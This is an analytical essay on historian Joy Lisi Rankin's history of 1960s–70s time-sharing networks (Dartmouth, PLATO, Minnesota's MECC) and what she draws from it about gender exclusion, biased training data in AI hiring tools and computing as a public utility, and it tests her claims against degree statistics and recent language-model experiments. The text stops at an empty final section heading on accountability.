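# Joy Lisi Rankin on what computing history implies for AI ethics and governance

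## Who is Joy Lisi Rankin, and what history does she draw on?

Joy Lisi Rankin is a historian of computing. Her 2018 book from Harvard University Press, *A People's History of Computing in the United States*, is about students and teachers who used shared computer networks in the 1960s and 1970s, before personal computers became common. She later connected this history to artificial intelligence at the AI Now Institute, a New York University center that studied the social effects of AI, where she led a research program on gender, race and power in AI. She told Overdue Conversations, a Columbia University Libraries podcast, that nobody can do responsible AI "without reckoning with history and past inequity".

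### Career and public statements

Rankin majored in mathematics and history at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the 1990s. She then spent almost ten years launching educational programs that used technology, including a website for learners of English and online courses for rural students. In *Not the Silicon Valley Mythology*, an October 2018 Lady Science podcast interview, she recalled that teachers and students kept finding unplanned uses for the software. When she went on to a PhD in history, her reading on computing dealt mostly with IBM, Apple, Microsoft and the military, and she remembered thinking, "Where are we, and where are my students and my educators?"

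Around 2018, her profile on Women Also Know History, a directory of historians, listed her affiliation as Michigan State University. Her dates at AI Now are less clear. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), the institute's report on gender, race and power in AI, came out in April 2019, before she led the program on that subject. She held the post by 1 October 2020, the date the AI Now Institute gives for an essay in which she mentions it. Penguin Random House's biography, *Joy Lisi Rankin*, still places her there, but the hosts of a podcast recorded in April 2024 introduced her only as "an author, historian, and academic". The biography may well be out of date, and her present position is unclear.

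Her public statements that bear on AI, or come near it, are these:

- October 2018: the Lady Science interview, given as the book came out. She talks about the history of networks and about the conduct of large technology companies. AI does not come up.
- 1 October 2020: Rankin's essay "Whitewashing Tech: Why the Erasures of the Past Matter Today", written for AI Now in the months after the police killings of George Floyd and Breonna Taylor. The website People of Color in Tech republished it on 5 January 2021.
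- Probably late 2020: the Columbia interview. The library posted the transcript in December 2021, but the speakers refer to the pandemic, the "ongoing uprisings against white supremacy" and the election as current events, which points to an earlier recording.
- April 2024: Computing Up's *Computing Then And Now with Joy Lisi Rankin* (2025), a conversation about the history of computing and its "systemic biases". The hosts released it a year late, on 27 April 2025.

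She also wrote for the magazine Lady Science, where she was a contributing editor. Her essays there include "Queens of Code" (June 2015), "Lady Wranglers" (November 2016) and "Eugenics: Policing Everything" (June 2017), all published before she joined AI Now.

Nearly all of Rankin's attributable statements on AI come from one short essay and a few answers in one interview. Her research is on an earlier period, and understanding why she thinks AI needs history has to start there. She published on social computing in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* in 2014 and on Minnesota's school networks in *Information and Culture* in 2015, and the book grew out of that work.

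### From punched cards to time-sharing

Rankin opens the book's first chapter in 1958, with the Dartmouth mathematics professor Tom Kurtz traveling to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run a computer program. Dartmouth belonged to a regional computing center there, about three hours away by train.

Kurtz wrote his program by hand, then punched it onto cardboard cards, on which a hole in a given position stood for a letter, number or symbol. He packed several hundred cards, his own and his colleagues', into a steel box and caught the 6:20 train to Boston. At MIT he gave the cards to an employee and went for a walk, because he would not be operating the computer himself. The center's operators gathered many people's programs into a batch and ran them one after another. Late in the afternoon Kurtz collected his printouts, and on the train home he saw that they contained error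 reports, which a misplaced period or a single wrong hole could cause. He would correct the cards over the following days and make the trip again two weeks later.

This was batch processing, and it made economic sense. In 1962 General Electric priced one of its average mainframes, with auxiliary equipment, at nearly $240,000, or close to $2 million in 2018 dollars. The machine sat idle when a lone user loaded cards and waited for a printout. Batching kept the processor busy but made people wait. A General Electric consultant conceded in 1963 that "everyone puts up with this computer accessibility bottleneck".

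Time-sharing reverses the priority. Telephone lines connect many terminals to one central computer. At Dartmouth the terminals were teletypewriters, which resembled electric typewriters and printed both the user's typing and the computer's replies. While running one person's program, the computer repeatedly pauses to check for requests from other terminals, gives each a small slice of processing time, and then returns to the first program. Rankin explained to Overdue Conversations that the name refers to this division of the computer's time, not to users booking the machine for ten minutes each. The slices are short enough that every user gets an answer within seconds. A user who gets an error message can retype the faulty line and rerun the program immediately, so work that took Kurtz weeks takes minutes.

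By September 1968, Greg Dobbs, a Dartmouth student, could walk a few hundred yards from his dormitory to the computing center, sit down among about thirty others, type HELLO to log in, and play a game of football against the computer.

Time-sharing alone did not bring this about. In *Back to BASIC*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine article adapted from the book, Rankin notes that MIT and Carnegie Mellon also had time-sharing systems in the 1960s, but scientists and engineers were almost the only people who used them. She explains the difference with an analogy she believes was Kurtz's own. Readers in a library with closed stacks hand over a slip and wait for one book, while readers in a library with open stacks can browse and find things they were not looking for. Dartmouth chose the open-stack model for its computing. The distinction matters for her argument because it treats access as an institution's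 decision rather than a result of the hardware.

### Who got access

In 1961 or 1962, Kurtz proposed to his colleague John Kemeny that Dartmouth use time-sharing to give all its students free access to computing. Undergraduates led by Michael Busch and John McGeachie programmed the system, which started running in 1964.

Kemeny and Kurtz also wrote a new language for it, BASIC (Beginner's All-purpose Symbolic Instruction Code), which Rankin writes that people could learn in minutes and master in hours. She gives an example from 1967, when a senior at Williams College needed 50 hours to write a program for scoring ski jumps in FORTRAN, then a leading programming language, while a Vermont ski instructor wrote a similar program in BASIC in 10 hours. The comparison was not controlled, since both the people and the programs differed, but the rate of use at Dartmouth is also consistent with her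 claim, as 80 percent of students and 40 percent of the faculty used the network.

From 1967 to 1970, the Dartmouth Secondary School Project connected 18 high schools between Connecticut and Maine to the college's network, some in farming communities and some elite boarding schools. Computing time was free, but each school had to rent a teletype and pay for the long-distance line. Students kept the teletypes in use for up to 12 hours a day, six days a week, and some boys at Phillips Exeter Academy got up at 4 a.m. to use one. Students wrote programs that composed haiku, prepared tax returns and laid out a school newspaper. They also passed news between schools over the network, when long-distance calls cost more than most students could afford.

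The openness had limits. Dartmouth admitted only men as undergraduates until 1972, and its students were mostly white and well off, which influenced the network's culture.

BASIC spread further than the network did. In California, the BASIC enthusiast Bob Albrecht created the People's Computer Company, whose newspaper promoted the language with jokes and cartoons. In Minnesota, BASIC became the language of the schools. TIES, a cooperative of school districts around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, ran a time-sharing network, and in the early 1970s teachers used BASIC on the Minneapolis schools' system to write *The Oregon Trail*, a game about leading settlers west that a generation of American children later played. By the middle of the decade, the state's Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (MECC) was running a network for schools across Minnesota. Of the places Rankin studied, Minnesota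 came closest to access for everyone, at least among school-age children, because they did not have to get into a selective college first.

PLATO, at the University of Illinois, began as a teaching machine. One of its first uses, in 1963, was an interactive quiz that taught nursing students how to treat heart attacks, according to *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, Gillian Terzis's review of Rankin's book in The Nation. PLATO's terminals eventually had plasma screens, while Dartmouth's used paper. Rankin says that by 1975 PLATO had about 1,000 terminals around the United States and tens of thousands of users. A student in Chicago who was stuck on a program could exchange typed messages in real time with an instructor elsewhere in Illinois and share the screen. Users also posted to "notes files", running discussions that Rankin compares to Reddit threads. They played games, organized, and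 gossiped, and some harassed women.

Much of this is known because of the kind of records Rankin looked for. When Dartmouth's archivists offered her the papers of Kemeny and Kurtz, she asked instead for the computer center's files and newsletters. In Minnesota, she built a chapter on a thin folder of TIES newsletters. PLATO's administrators deleted the notes files every two weeks to free memory, but they printed them first, and the printouts survive.

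### From computing citizens to computing consumers

Rankin uses this material to challenge the usual story of computing's origins, which she calls the Silicon Valley mythology. By her account, hundreds of thousands of ordinary students and teachers were writing programs for their own purposes, playing games together and sending each other messages before there was an Apple computer to buy. That is a large number for a country that had about six thousand computer installations at the start of the 1960s, though it was a small part of a population of some 200 million. In the usual story, computing belongs to big institutions until a few gifted men start Apple and Microsoft and put a machine in every home, and Facebook and Google follow. Rankin also calls this a "founding fathers" story, and she objects partly to its moral, that only a few people can create change.

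While writing the book, she struggled with what to call these people. "Users" seemed too passive for people who were making things, and "programmers" or "authors" left out the community. She settled on "computing citizens", meaning anyone who had access to, belonged to or took part in a computing community. The term also points to the schools, universities, state governments and the National Science Foundation that made the access possible. Some promoters of time-sharing expected computing to become a public utility, like electricity or water.

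The definition is broad and depends more on access than on power. A pupil with an hour a week at a teletype counts as a citizen, whether or not anyone consulted the pupil about running the network.

Rankin contrasts the citizen with the consumer, who buys a finished machine. She told Lady Science that the arrival of the personal computer, which most histories celebrate, was "in some ways" a loss for the people in her book, because they gave up a network where they shared programs and had company for an isolated machine that each person or school had to pay for. She is harsher about Steve Jobs in the Columbia interview. She sees his talent as persuading people that they needed to buy computers and making them forget that many Americans had used computing for two decades without buying anything.

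Rankin told Lady Science that the networks "were not the product of the military-industrial complex" and described them as civilian projects at public schools and universities. That description fits Minnesota well, but Dartmouth is a private college, and PLATO came out of a laboratory with military funding, as she said in the later interview. Her claim still holds in a narrower sense, in that students and teachers decided what to do with these networks, whoever had paid for the equipment.

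### What reviewers made of the book

Historians reviewed the book in the profession's main journals, among them Louise Benjamin in the *Journal of American History*, Janet Abbate in the *American Historical Review* and Amy Sue Bix (2019) in the *History of Education Quarterly*. Reviewers writing for general readers largely accepted its account of what happened. Lara Freidenfelds, a historian of health and parenting, wrote in Nursing Clio's *Take Back the Net* (2019) that she had credited Mark Zuckerberg and his peers with the networked world until she read it. She accepted Rankin's "new origin story" in full, adding only that the early networks "were not utopias", which Rankin also says. A *Los Angeles Review of Books* review, quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, credited Rankin with recovering a forgotten decade between the mainframe and the personal computer. Rankin has also said that Kurtz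 wrote to her that reading the book was like being there. Kurtz took part in the events and the book portrays him favorably, so his praise supports her details more than her thesis.

The historian Joshua Specht called the book a major revision and thought it held enough evidence to discredit the Silicon Valley myth, but he judged the familiar story incomplete rather than unimportant. Writing in the Australian Book Review (2019), he described the world of BASIC and hobbyist newsletters as "the fertile soil from which personal computing grew". He thus emphasizes continuity, whereas Rankin emphasizes a break, and there is evidence for both views. The Digital Equipment Corporation put BASIC on its minicomputers and published teaching materials to go with them, and Apple did much the same a decade later. But the shared network did not survive the move to personal computers, most of which had no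 connection to one another in the 1980s. When networks returned to ordinary life in the 1990s, private companies ran them.

Specht doubted that the myth would go away, because it supports a belief that great achievements come from business and the profit motive. He wanted Rankin to say more about the myth's power and about how her alternative history could be used. Her essay for AI Now, eighteen months later, can be read as a partial answer.

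## How does she think past exclusion enters AI?

Rankin argues that past exclusion enters AI through the people who build technology and the data that later systems learn from. She has not set out this argument in one place, so the order of the steps here is reconstructed from her Dartmouth research, "Whitewashing Tech" and the Columbia interview. A technology takes on the norms of the people who build and run it, and keeps them as it spreads. Institutional records also preserve past decisions about people and the categories behind those decisions. An AI system that learns from such records repeats the decisions. She concludes that responsible AI work has to include studying the past.

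Her evidence about builders comes mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, while her evidence about data comes from recent AI, so a reader could accept one part of her argument and doubt the other.

### The male culture of the Dartmouth network

Rankin makes the case about builders most compactly in her Slate essay *Tech-Bro Culture Was Written in the Code* (November 2018), adapted from the book. Dartmouth opened its Kiewit Computation Center in 1966 between the college green and Fraternity Row. Students brought dates there before and after football games to show off their programming. One planned to have a BASIC program hold a romantic message until his Winter Carnival date arrived. Students who worked at the center mocked novices for thinking the teletype was the computer, and slipped lines of nonsense into other people's printouts. A compiler written at the college in 1962 was named SCALP, in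 keeping with the college's unofficial mascot, a caricature of a Native American.

The professors shared this culture. The network had at least three football games, and Vee's *BASIC FTBALL and Computer Programming for All* (2023) traces one to Kemeny, who wrote its 239 lines on a Sunday in November 1965, the day after Dartmouth beat Princeton. Vee agrees with Rankin that the computing lab was a masculine place but adds qualifications. Many of the students who worked with Kemeny and Kurtz were on work-study support, so they were not all rich. A 13-year-old, Julia Hawthorne, wrote a checkers program. Kemeny had no control over admissions in 1965, and he later pushed for the admission of women as president of the college.

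The network's expansion favored similar people. Seven of the first nine schools to connect were private and all-male, and the private schools got 72 hours of access a week, compared with 40 for the public schools. Rankin does not explain the difference. It may not reflect a preference at Dartmouth, since boarding schools can keep a room open in the evening more easily than day schools can, but it still left public school students with less access.

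Women worked at Kiewit throughout its early years as programmers, operators and librarians. Janet Price, who joined in 1968, lectured on FORTRAN and wrote programs for the faculty. According to the review in The Nation, the center's newsletter called her "Mrs. Price" despite her doctorate, while giving her colleagues their academic titles. When Lois Woodard, an editor, left, the newsletter reported which General Electric training program her husband would join. Few women looked for work at Kiewit even after they could enroll as undergraduates.

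Rankin argues that a group of affluent young white men at Dartmouth built a computing culture that reflected, and in some ways amplified, the norms they already lived by. They did not have to intend this, and she told Overdue Conversations that some people misread her as saying the students set out to make computing masculine. She does not apply this to AI developers in the interview, but it is reasonable to infer that she would, since she says technology in general partly mirrors society and partly amplifies it.

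PLATO is a useful comparison with Dartmouth because it grew up at a large public university with its own software and users. Women there complained of unwanted sexual attention, and some users shared pornographic images of women while protesting against censorship. The harassment also happened offline, with crank calls and physical threats in computer labs and restrooms. When the Columbia interviewer asked whether the same problems would have arisen had computing taken a different path, Rankin agreed completely that they would have. If she is right, much of the cause lay in American society, of which Dartmouth was one example.

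In *A response to a SIGCIS Command Line panel session presentation on PLATO* (May 2017), a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, Brian Dear of the PLATO History Project wrote that Rankin's recent conference talk on gender and PLATO contained numerous factual errors. He reported that all the people he had contacted who were named in the talk shared his concerns. The historian Marie Hicks, who had helped organize the conference, called Rankin a careful scholar and said that Dear's critique read like a personal attack. Another list member found the critique well considered and asked Rankin to answer it. Dear said that he welcomed research on sexism in computing and was disputing the talk's facts. The dispute concerned a 20-minute talk given a year and a half before Rankin's book came out, so it does not show that the book contains the same errors.

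### Can one college explain a national pattern?

Rankin names several routes by which Dartmouth's culture could have spread: the network itself, the BASIC language, and a presidential advisory committee on which Kemeny and Kurtz served. Hewlett-Packard and the Digital Equipment Corporation marketed "Dartmouth-like" systems, and Kiewit boasted in a report that perhaps millions of students had learned computing in the Dartmouth style. The games certainly spread, since Vee found versions of the football program in a book of BASIC games that Digital published in 1973. It is much harder to show that attitudes toward women spread with the code, and the Slate essay offers no direct evidence from the people who received it.

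Degree statistics provide a rough test. In "Whitewashing Tech", Rankin writes that women earned nearly 40 percent of undergraduate computer science degrees in the mid-1980s and 15 percent by 2010. The official figures, from the US Department of Education's statistics agency (NCES, 2022), cover bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences.

| Academic year | Women | Men | Women's share |
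|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 199 | 1,345 | 12.9% |
| 1983–84 | 12,023 | 20,416 | 37.1% |
| 1985–86 | 15,129 | 27,208 | 35.7% |
| 1992–93 | 6,913 | 17,606 | 28.2% |
| 2002–03 | 15,483 | 41,950 | 27.0% |
| 2008–09 | 6,779 | 31,213 | 17.8% |
| 2009–10 | 7,179 | 32,414 | 18.1% |
| 2020–21 | 22,953 | 81,921 | 21.9% |

Her first figure is a fair rounding. Her second is about three points too low, though the fall is still dramatic. Women's share has partly recovered since then. They made up 24.4 percent of computer science enrollment at the departments that answered the 2025 survey of the Computing Research Association (CRA).

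The Dartmouth explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Women's share of degrees almost tripled between 1970 and 1984, when BASIC and school networks were spreading fastest. A masculine culture might still have kept the share lower than it would otherwise have been, or taken a generation to have an effect, but neither can be seen in the figures alone. Rankin's essay also lists veterans returning from the Second World War as one of the forces that pushed women out. They may have displaced women in the 1940s, but that cannot explain a decline that began forty years later.

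The historian Thomas Misa has the most detailed rival account. For *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021), he assembled 50,000 records from 1950 to 1980, drawn from the archives of computer user groups and the attendance and membership lists of the Association for Computing Machinery. He calls it a "widespread but inaccurate impression" that women were the majority in early programming. In *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024), he reports that women's share of attendance at meetings of SHARE, one of the user groups, rose to roughly 12 percent by 1973, and that women held over a quarter of its manager and officer posts by the late 1980s. Rankin does not say that women were ever the majority, but she does say that men pushed them out as computing gained prestige, and Misa's data show women's participation growing during much of the period in which she places this.

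Misa's data do show signs of gender bias. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) reports that women were statistically significantly underrepresented among authors at the leading software engineering conference in a dozen years between 1976 and 2010. But *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science* (Misa, 2024) reports that women's authorship rose in all 13 of the research groups it covers from 1970 to 2000, while women's share of undergraduate computing degrees rose and then fell. A single cause acting steadily across all of computing would not produce such different trends.

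Another explanation is the spread of home computers. *The engineering and tech gender gap has barely budged in 50 years* (Olson, 2026) recalls a 2014 investigation by NPR's Planet Money, which found that the decline began as personal computers, advertised mainly to men and boys, entered American homes. Boys could then arrive at college with years of practice. Popular books reinforced the image of computing as male. *Gender Codes* (2010), a collection edited by Misa, reports that one of the 72 computer scientists profiled in three such books was a woman. The home-computer explanation fits the dates better than Dartmouth does. It also fits Rankin's criticism of the shift to personal computers, although she usually blames that shift for ending public access rather than for driving women away.

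The job market may matter too. Nearly all of the fall in women's share of computer science degrees happened during two slumps in the total number of degrees. From 1986 to 1993, the number of women graduating fell by 54 percent and the number of men by 35 percent. From 2003 to 2009, the declines were 56 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Women's share barely changed in the decade between. CRA's *Sustained Fall in Share of Undergrad CS Degrees Granted to Women* (2006) adds that the number of women graduating grew by half between 1983 and 2002, even as their share dropped from 36 to 27 percent. Culture could still explain why women left faster than men when job prospects worsened.

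Exclusion also arose in Britain, without Dartmouth. Hicks's research, summarized in the Computer History Museum's *Women, Gender, Sexuality, and Computing History*, covers the 1940s to the 1970s and finds that British institutions undervalued computing work because women did it. Dartmouth is good evidence that a technology can take on the habits of its builders, but it was at most one cause of the national pattern in the United States, and there is a stronger case for the home computer.

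### Five forms of erasure

"Whitewashing Tech" moves from one college to computing as a whole. Rankin uses "erasure" broadly, for lost credit and also for lost pay and lost jobs, and she describes five forms:

1. Other people take the credit. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell, led the Mathematical Tables Project, a team of nearly 450 people who calculated tables for the government, the military and scientists from the 1930s. For most of her time there, her supervisor Arnold Lowan received credit for papers she wrote.
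2. Employers and colleagues undervalue work because of who does it. Navajo women made semiconductors for the company Fairchild, which benefited from the idea that their skilled work was a feminine "labor of love".
3. Employers push people out as a field gains prestige. The British Civil Service replaced experienced women in computing with men who lacked their qualifications.
4. Companies select for masculine traits. In the 1960s they hired programmers using personality profiles drawn from the programmers they already had, whose apparent lack of interest in people became part of the job's image.
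5. Public accounts present women as users and not producers. At Kiewit's dedication in 1966, Kemeny described housewives using home terminals to plan balanced menus, though women held technical jobs on the Dartmouth network.

In the last example, Rankin writes that women were "already working in key roles" when Kemeny spoke. She names Price, Diane Hills and Dianne Mather as application programmers, and Nancy Broadhead, who managed user services. But according to Rankin's own Slate essay, Price arrived in 1968 and Hills and Mather in 1969, all after Kemeny spoke. Her point may still hold because of Broadhead.

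The second and third forms also explain her view of automation. When Overdue Conversations asked about fears that AI will destroy jobs, she replied that technology neither destroys nor creates jobs but "changes how work is done" and how society values different kinds of labor. Her example is the word "computer", which used to mean a person, often a woman, who did calculations. As computing became prestigious, she said, the better-paid jobs went to men and the jobs women held lost status.

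The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the job of human computer did disappear. Her point about value is more convincing, and Hicks's findings on Britain support it.

### The pipeline explanation

Technology firms often say that they hire few women or Black workers because too few qualified ones apply. Rankin rejects this pipeline explanation because it places the problem before hiring and ignores the company's role. She argues that people from these groups have always done technical work, so firms should change their own practices and the attitudes of existing staff. She also distrusts the firms' progress reports. Google, for instance, began counting multiracial employees in more than one racial category, which makes its figures look better and makes them harder to compare with earlier years.

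West and colleagues made a fuller case in their 2019 report. In 2016, Facebook's chief diversity officer attributed the company's slow progress on diversity largely to public education. But that same year, 91 large Silicon Valley firms drew on the same national workforce and hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial workers than Facebook did. A shortage of candidates cannot explain differences between firms that compete for the same people. West and colleagues also point to "underleveling", the practice of hiring women and people of color into junior posts when they have the skills for senior ones.

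There is also good evidence for the pipeline explanation. Fortune (2015) reported that by the time they reached college, one in five young men planned to major in engineering or computing, compared with one in 17 young women. About 40 percent of students who entered a computing major went on to work professionally in the field, with similar rates for men and women. Given those numbers, even a perfectly fair employer would hire many more men than women. But the figures don't cover what happens after the first job, which is largely what Rankin's complaint is about. The two explanations may also reinforce each other, since a field's reputation affects who chooses to study it. Rankin is right that recruitment alone will not fix a firm's culture, but her essay gives too little weight to how early the gap between men and women appears.

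### How data carry the past into AI

"Data always has a history," Rankin told Overdue Conversations. She compared datasets to archives because people decide what to collect and how to classify it in both, and those decisions reflect values. Her examples include hiring software and facial recognition, which some colleges used to monitor online exams and which she said works far worse for Black people and women.

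West and colleagues give the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of over 15,000 images for facial recognition research, which draws on news photographs from the early 2000s. The news of the time mostly showed white men in positions of fame and power, and only 7 percent of the images are of Black people. Researchers who trained a system on the collection therefore gave it far fewer examples of Black faces, without anyone having to write a discriminatory rule. To understand why, they needed to know something about the news media that supplied the pictures.

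Rankin's example of a biased system is Amazon's hiring tool, which "Whitewashing Tech" covers in one sentence. She attributes its bias against women to the company's past hiring practices and to a "mirror-tocracy" in which employers reward people who resemble themselves. The main public account is Dastin's 2018 Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Amazon's engineers trained the tool on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. It learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team.

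The case supports Rankin's claim that a model can turn an old imbalance into a rule. It is weaker evidence for her view that the fault lies inside the company, because the Reuters account does not show how much of the imbalance came from the pipeline of applicants and how much from a company culture that shaped whom Amazon hired.

Experiments on language models complicate the claim further, because the bias does not always follow the historical pattern:

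- An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names randomized to suggest race and gender. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. The differences could shift a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.
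- Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two matched résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions the models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time. When they rated résumés one at a time, the difference was negligible.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company's name and a highly selective hiring standard. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favor of Black over white candidates and women over men.

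These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still count against the strongest version of Rankin's position. She writes that AI models encode "all of the assumptions, inequities, and oppressions" of society and that there is "no escaping this". A model that simply repeated past hiring would not prefer women. The penalty for Black men in the first experiment matches the historical pattern, but the result was the reverse in the third experiment.

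One likely reason is that developers train language models further after the models have learned from existing text, partly to discourage discrimination, and this training may overcorrect. The experiments do not establish that cause. If overcorrection is the cause, it fits Rankin's idea that builders leave their norms in what they build, but it undermines her idea that the system repeats the past. If a bias in either direction counted as confirming her argument, the argument would not predict anything.

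Her practical conclusion doesn't require all of this to be true. She wants responsible AI to be "as much backward-looking and past-reckoning as it is forward-thinking", and she wants historians and others who can teach this past to take part in the field. An auditor can learn from history which groups to check and why a dataset leaves some of them out, but not which way a particular model leans. Finding that out requires running tests like Rozado's on the model an employer actually uses, with the instructions the employer gives it.

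## Does she think computing should be a public good, and what would that mean for AI?

Rankin thinks that computing on the networks of the 1960s and 1970s was a public resource for many Americans and "could have been moreso". She has not said that governments should own or run AI, and she doubts that public computing would by itself have protected people from racism or misogyny. Applying her history to AI therefore takes some inference, and the conclusion depends heavily on what "public" means.

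### The public utility model

Martin Greenberger (1964) compared computing with electric power in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article for The Atlantic. He taught management at MIT and had seen time-sharing there. He noted that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions or subtractions. He expected people to use a shared "information utility" for credit checks, stock trading, insurance and teaching. He acknowledged that the comparison failed in places, because sharing a computer used up some of its capacity and because computing, unlike electricity, is not a uniform product but depends on what each user tells the machine to do.

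Greenberger asked whether the government should regulate this utility. Electricity producers were regulated monopolies because their equipment was expensive and competitors would have laid wasteful duplicate lines. Computing could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the case for regulation, but the cost of writing large programming systems strengthened it. He also thought competition encouraged imagination and hard work, which counted against regulation. He left the choice open, though he predicted that one or two giant firms would probably dominate a private industry. His article is less definite than a history of the idea in the magazine Logic, which draws partly on Rankin and credits him with wanting a public, national utility.

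The word "public" covers several arrangements, which do not have to go together:

- **Public ownership:** a government or public body owns the computers and runs the service.
- **Public regulation:** the government sets rules on prices, service or competition, often for private companies. Consolidated Edison, one of Greenberger's examples, is a private company that sells electricity under public rules.
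- **Public funding:** the government pays for access, whoever owns the equipment. Dartmouth's network belonged to a private college but had federal grants.

Many computer utilities of the 1960s had no public owners, public money or regulatory powers. General Electric and other companies sold computing time to businesses. Around 1970, Honeywell charged schools $1,000 a month per connection, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Dale Eugene Lafrenz, MECC CEO* (1995). LaFrenz, a former mathematics teacher, helped to set up MECC, which is Rankin's best example of a public utility because it had all three.

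### How MECC became a business

Rankin (2019), in *How Minnesota Teachers Invented a Proto-Internet More Centered on Community Than Commerce*, explains that a 1943 state law let Minnesota's public bodies jointly form a new one. Eighteen school districts used the law in 1967 to create TIES. By the early 1970s the state had several such networks, their costs were rising, and students around Minneapolis and Saint Paul had far more access than those elsewhere. The state created MECC in 1973 to deal with both problems. In the 1974–75 school year, MECC connected about 800 terminals and served 84 percent of public school students. The percentage does not measure how much time each student got, and hundreds of students might share one teletype.

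MECC belonged to the state's education department, community colleges and state universities, and to the University of Minnesota. They bought its services at cost with money from the legislature, and its board had to approve their computing budgets.

The move to personal computers began around 1978, when a MECC employee came back from a California conference impressed by the Apple II. MECC bought five at a special price, but state rules required open bidding before a statewide purchase. LaFrenz recalled that the evaluation committee leaned toward Radio Shack's TRS-80, and that Apple won partly because Radio Shack would not follow the bidding rules. Ken Brumbaugh, who later ran MECC, told Juba (*A Pioneer Story*, 2017) that Apple's dealer delivered the bid 73 seconds before the deadline. MECC sold more than 500 Apple IIs in 1978–79. Steve Jobs later said, in an interview quoted by Smithsonian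 Magazine, "One of the things that built Apple II's was schools buying Apple II's."

MECC then converted its time-sharing programs, which teachers and its staff had written at public expense, to run on the Apple II. It had nearly 150 Apple II programs by 1979, according to a timeline on mecc.co.

Rankin illustrates the change with Linda Borry, a Minnesota mathematics teacher who wrote a program that made music. (The machine-made transcript of the Columbia interview calls her "Linda Bori Hausmann".) In the interview, Rankin dates the first version to the late 1960s, while her essay mentions a music experiment in 1972, which may have been a later stage of the same work. She says the program entered MECC's library and, under a sharing agreement, became Apple's music software by the early 1980s. When Rankin asked whether anyone had paid her for her intellectual property, Borry answered that TIES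 and MECC had paid her to work there and that their software was for the public's benefit. So the podcast's introduction is wrong to describe her as a librarian who was never paid. Rankin's point is that taxpayers had paid for software that a company later sold.

Schools in other states wanted MECC's programs too. For an annual fee, MECC let a district copy them for all its computers, and about 5,000 districts signed up. Brumbaugh remembered a study in which MECC had 46 percent of the market but only 5 percent of the revenue, so the fee was a bargain for schools. The fees still brought in enough that MECC no longer needed state money. In 1983 (according to LaFrenz) or 1984 (according to Juba), MECC became a for-profit corporation wholly owned by the state.

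The Minnesota Legislature's *Laws of Minnesota 1989, Chapter 202* authorized the sale of MECC on the condition that the buyer, and every later buyer, offer MECC's products to Minnesota schools at half the lowest price charged elsewhere. The state would hold the copyright on existing products and collect royalties, and any money left after debts and expenses would go to the state's permanent school fund.

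Education Week's *Technology Column* (1991) reported Minnesota's sale of MECC to an affiliate of North American Fund II, an acquisition fund, without giving a price. Juba puts the price at $5.25 million. By then families were buying computers, and MECC wanted to sell to them directly. Education Week (1995) reported that SoftKey, a consumer software publisher, had announced it would buy MECC, which had more than 190 titles, for about $370 million in stock. The private owners had invested in new products, including *The Oregon Trail II*, which cost $1 million to make and earned that back in a week, according to its lead designer. The difference between the two prices therefore doesn't measure what Minnesota lost, though it does raise the question of whether the state sold too cheaply. SoftKey's successor closed the Minnesota office in 1999.

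Computing turned from a public good into a consumer product in stages, although Rankin told Overdue Conversations that the change happened "pretty quickly and dramatically". MECC lost its control over school computing as districts bought their own machines, and it gave up state funding in the early 1980s, but it remained publicly owned until 1991. For several years it was a public body funded by sales, so the Apple contract alone did not end public computing in Minnesota.

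### What Rankin thinks a utility would have changed

Her strongest statement for public computing is in the 2019 essay, where she writes that students in other states would also have been computing citizens if those states had followed Minnesota's model. She was more careful in the interview, saying that historians are reluctant to speculate. She thought a utility could have put a terminal in every home, connected to a network from the start. She also thought the sale of personal computers removed much of the chance for a publicly funded system.

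She did not think treating computing as a utility would have made it fair. She expected the rules for a utility to cover providers, the cost of telephone lines and perhaps monopoly, but not to protect women, Black people or Indigenous people. In her view, American law tends to put one person's freedom to express hate above another's freedom from the harm it causes. A utility that prevented such harm would have needed the civil rights movement and computing to come together.

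The record partly supports her. Greenberger expected his utility to earn money both from processing sales and from selling the data about them, so his model allowed the commercial use of personal information that people now criticize. But people were already discussing protection from at least one kind of harm. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, a RAND Corporation paper from the 1960s, the engineer Paul Baran wanted professional licensing to help protect privacy, along with measures to remove the advantages of large companies. Federal law also barred racial discrimination in federally funded programs from 1964 and sex discrimination in federally funded education from 1972. Women on PLATO, a system run by a public university, still faced harassment in the 1970s, which suggests that formal rules alone would not have been enough.

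### Time-sharing and the cloud

Rankin distinguishes cloud computing, in which customers use a company's computers over the internet, from time-sharing. She said that time-sharing was about "equalizing access to a scarce resource", whereas the cloud seems to be more about storage and reaching one's files from anywhere. The two may have ended up looking alike, she said, but they started with different intentions. Her view differs from that of the scholar Tung-Hui Hu, who, according to Logic, sees the cloud as a return of the old utility model.

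Her description of the cloud leaves out its main use in AI, which is renting developers the enormous amounts of processing power they need to train models and answer users' requests. That power is scarce and expensive, as computer time was in the 1960s. Her contrast between time-sharing and the cloud is also too neat, since General Electric and Honeywell sold time-sharing for profit. It works better as a contrast between institutions, because Dartmouth and MECC used time-sharing to widen access, while a cloud company decides whom to serve and at what price.

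### What she says about accountability

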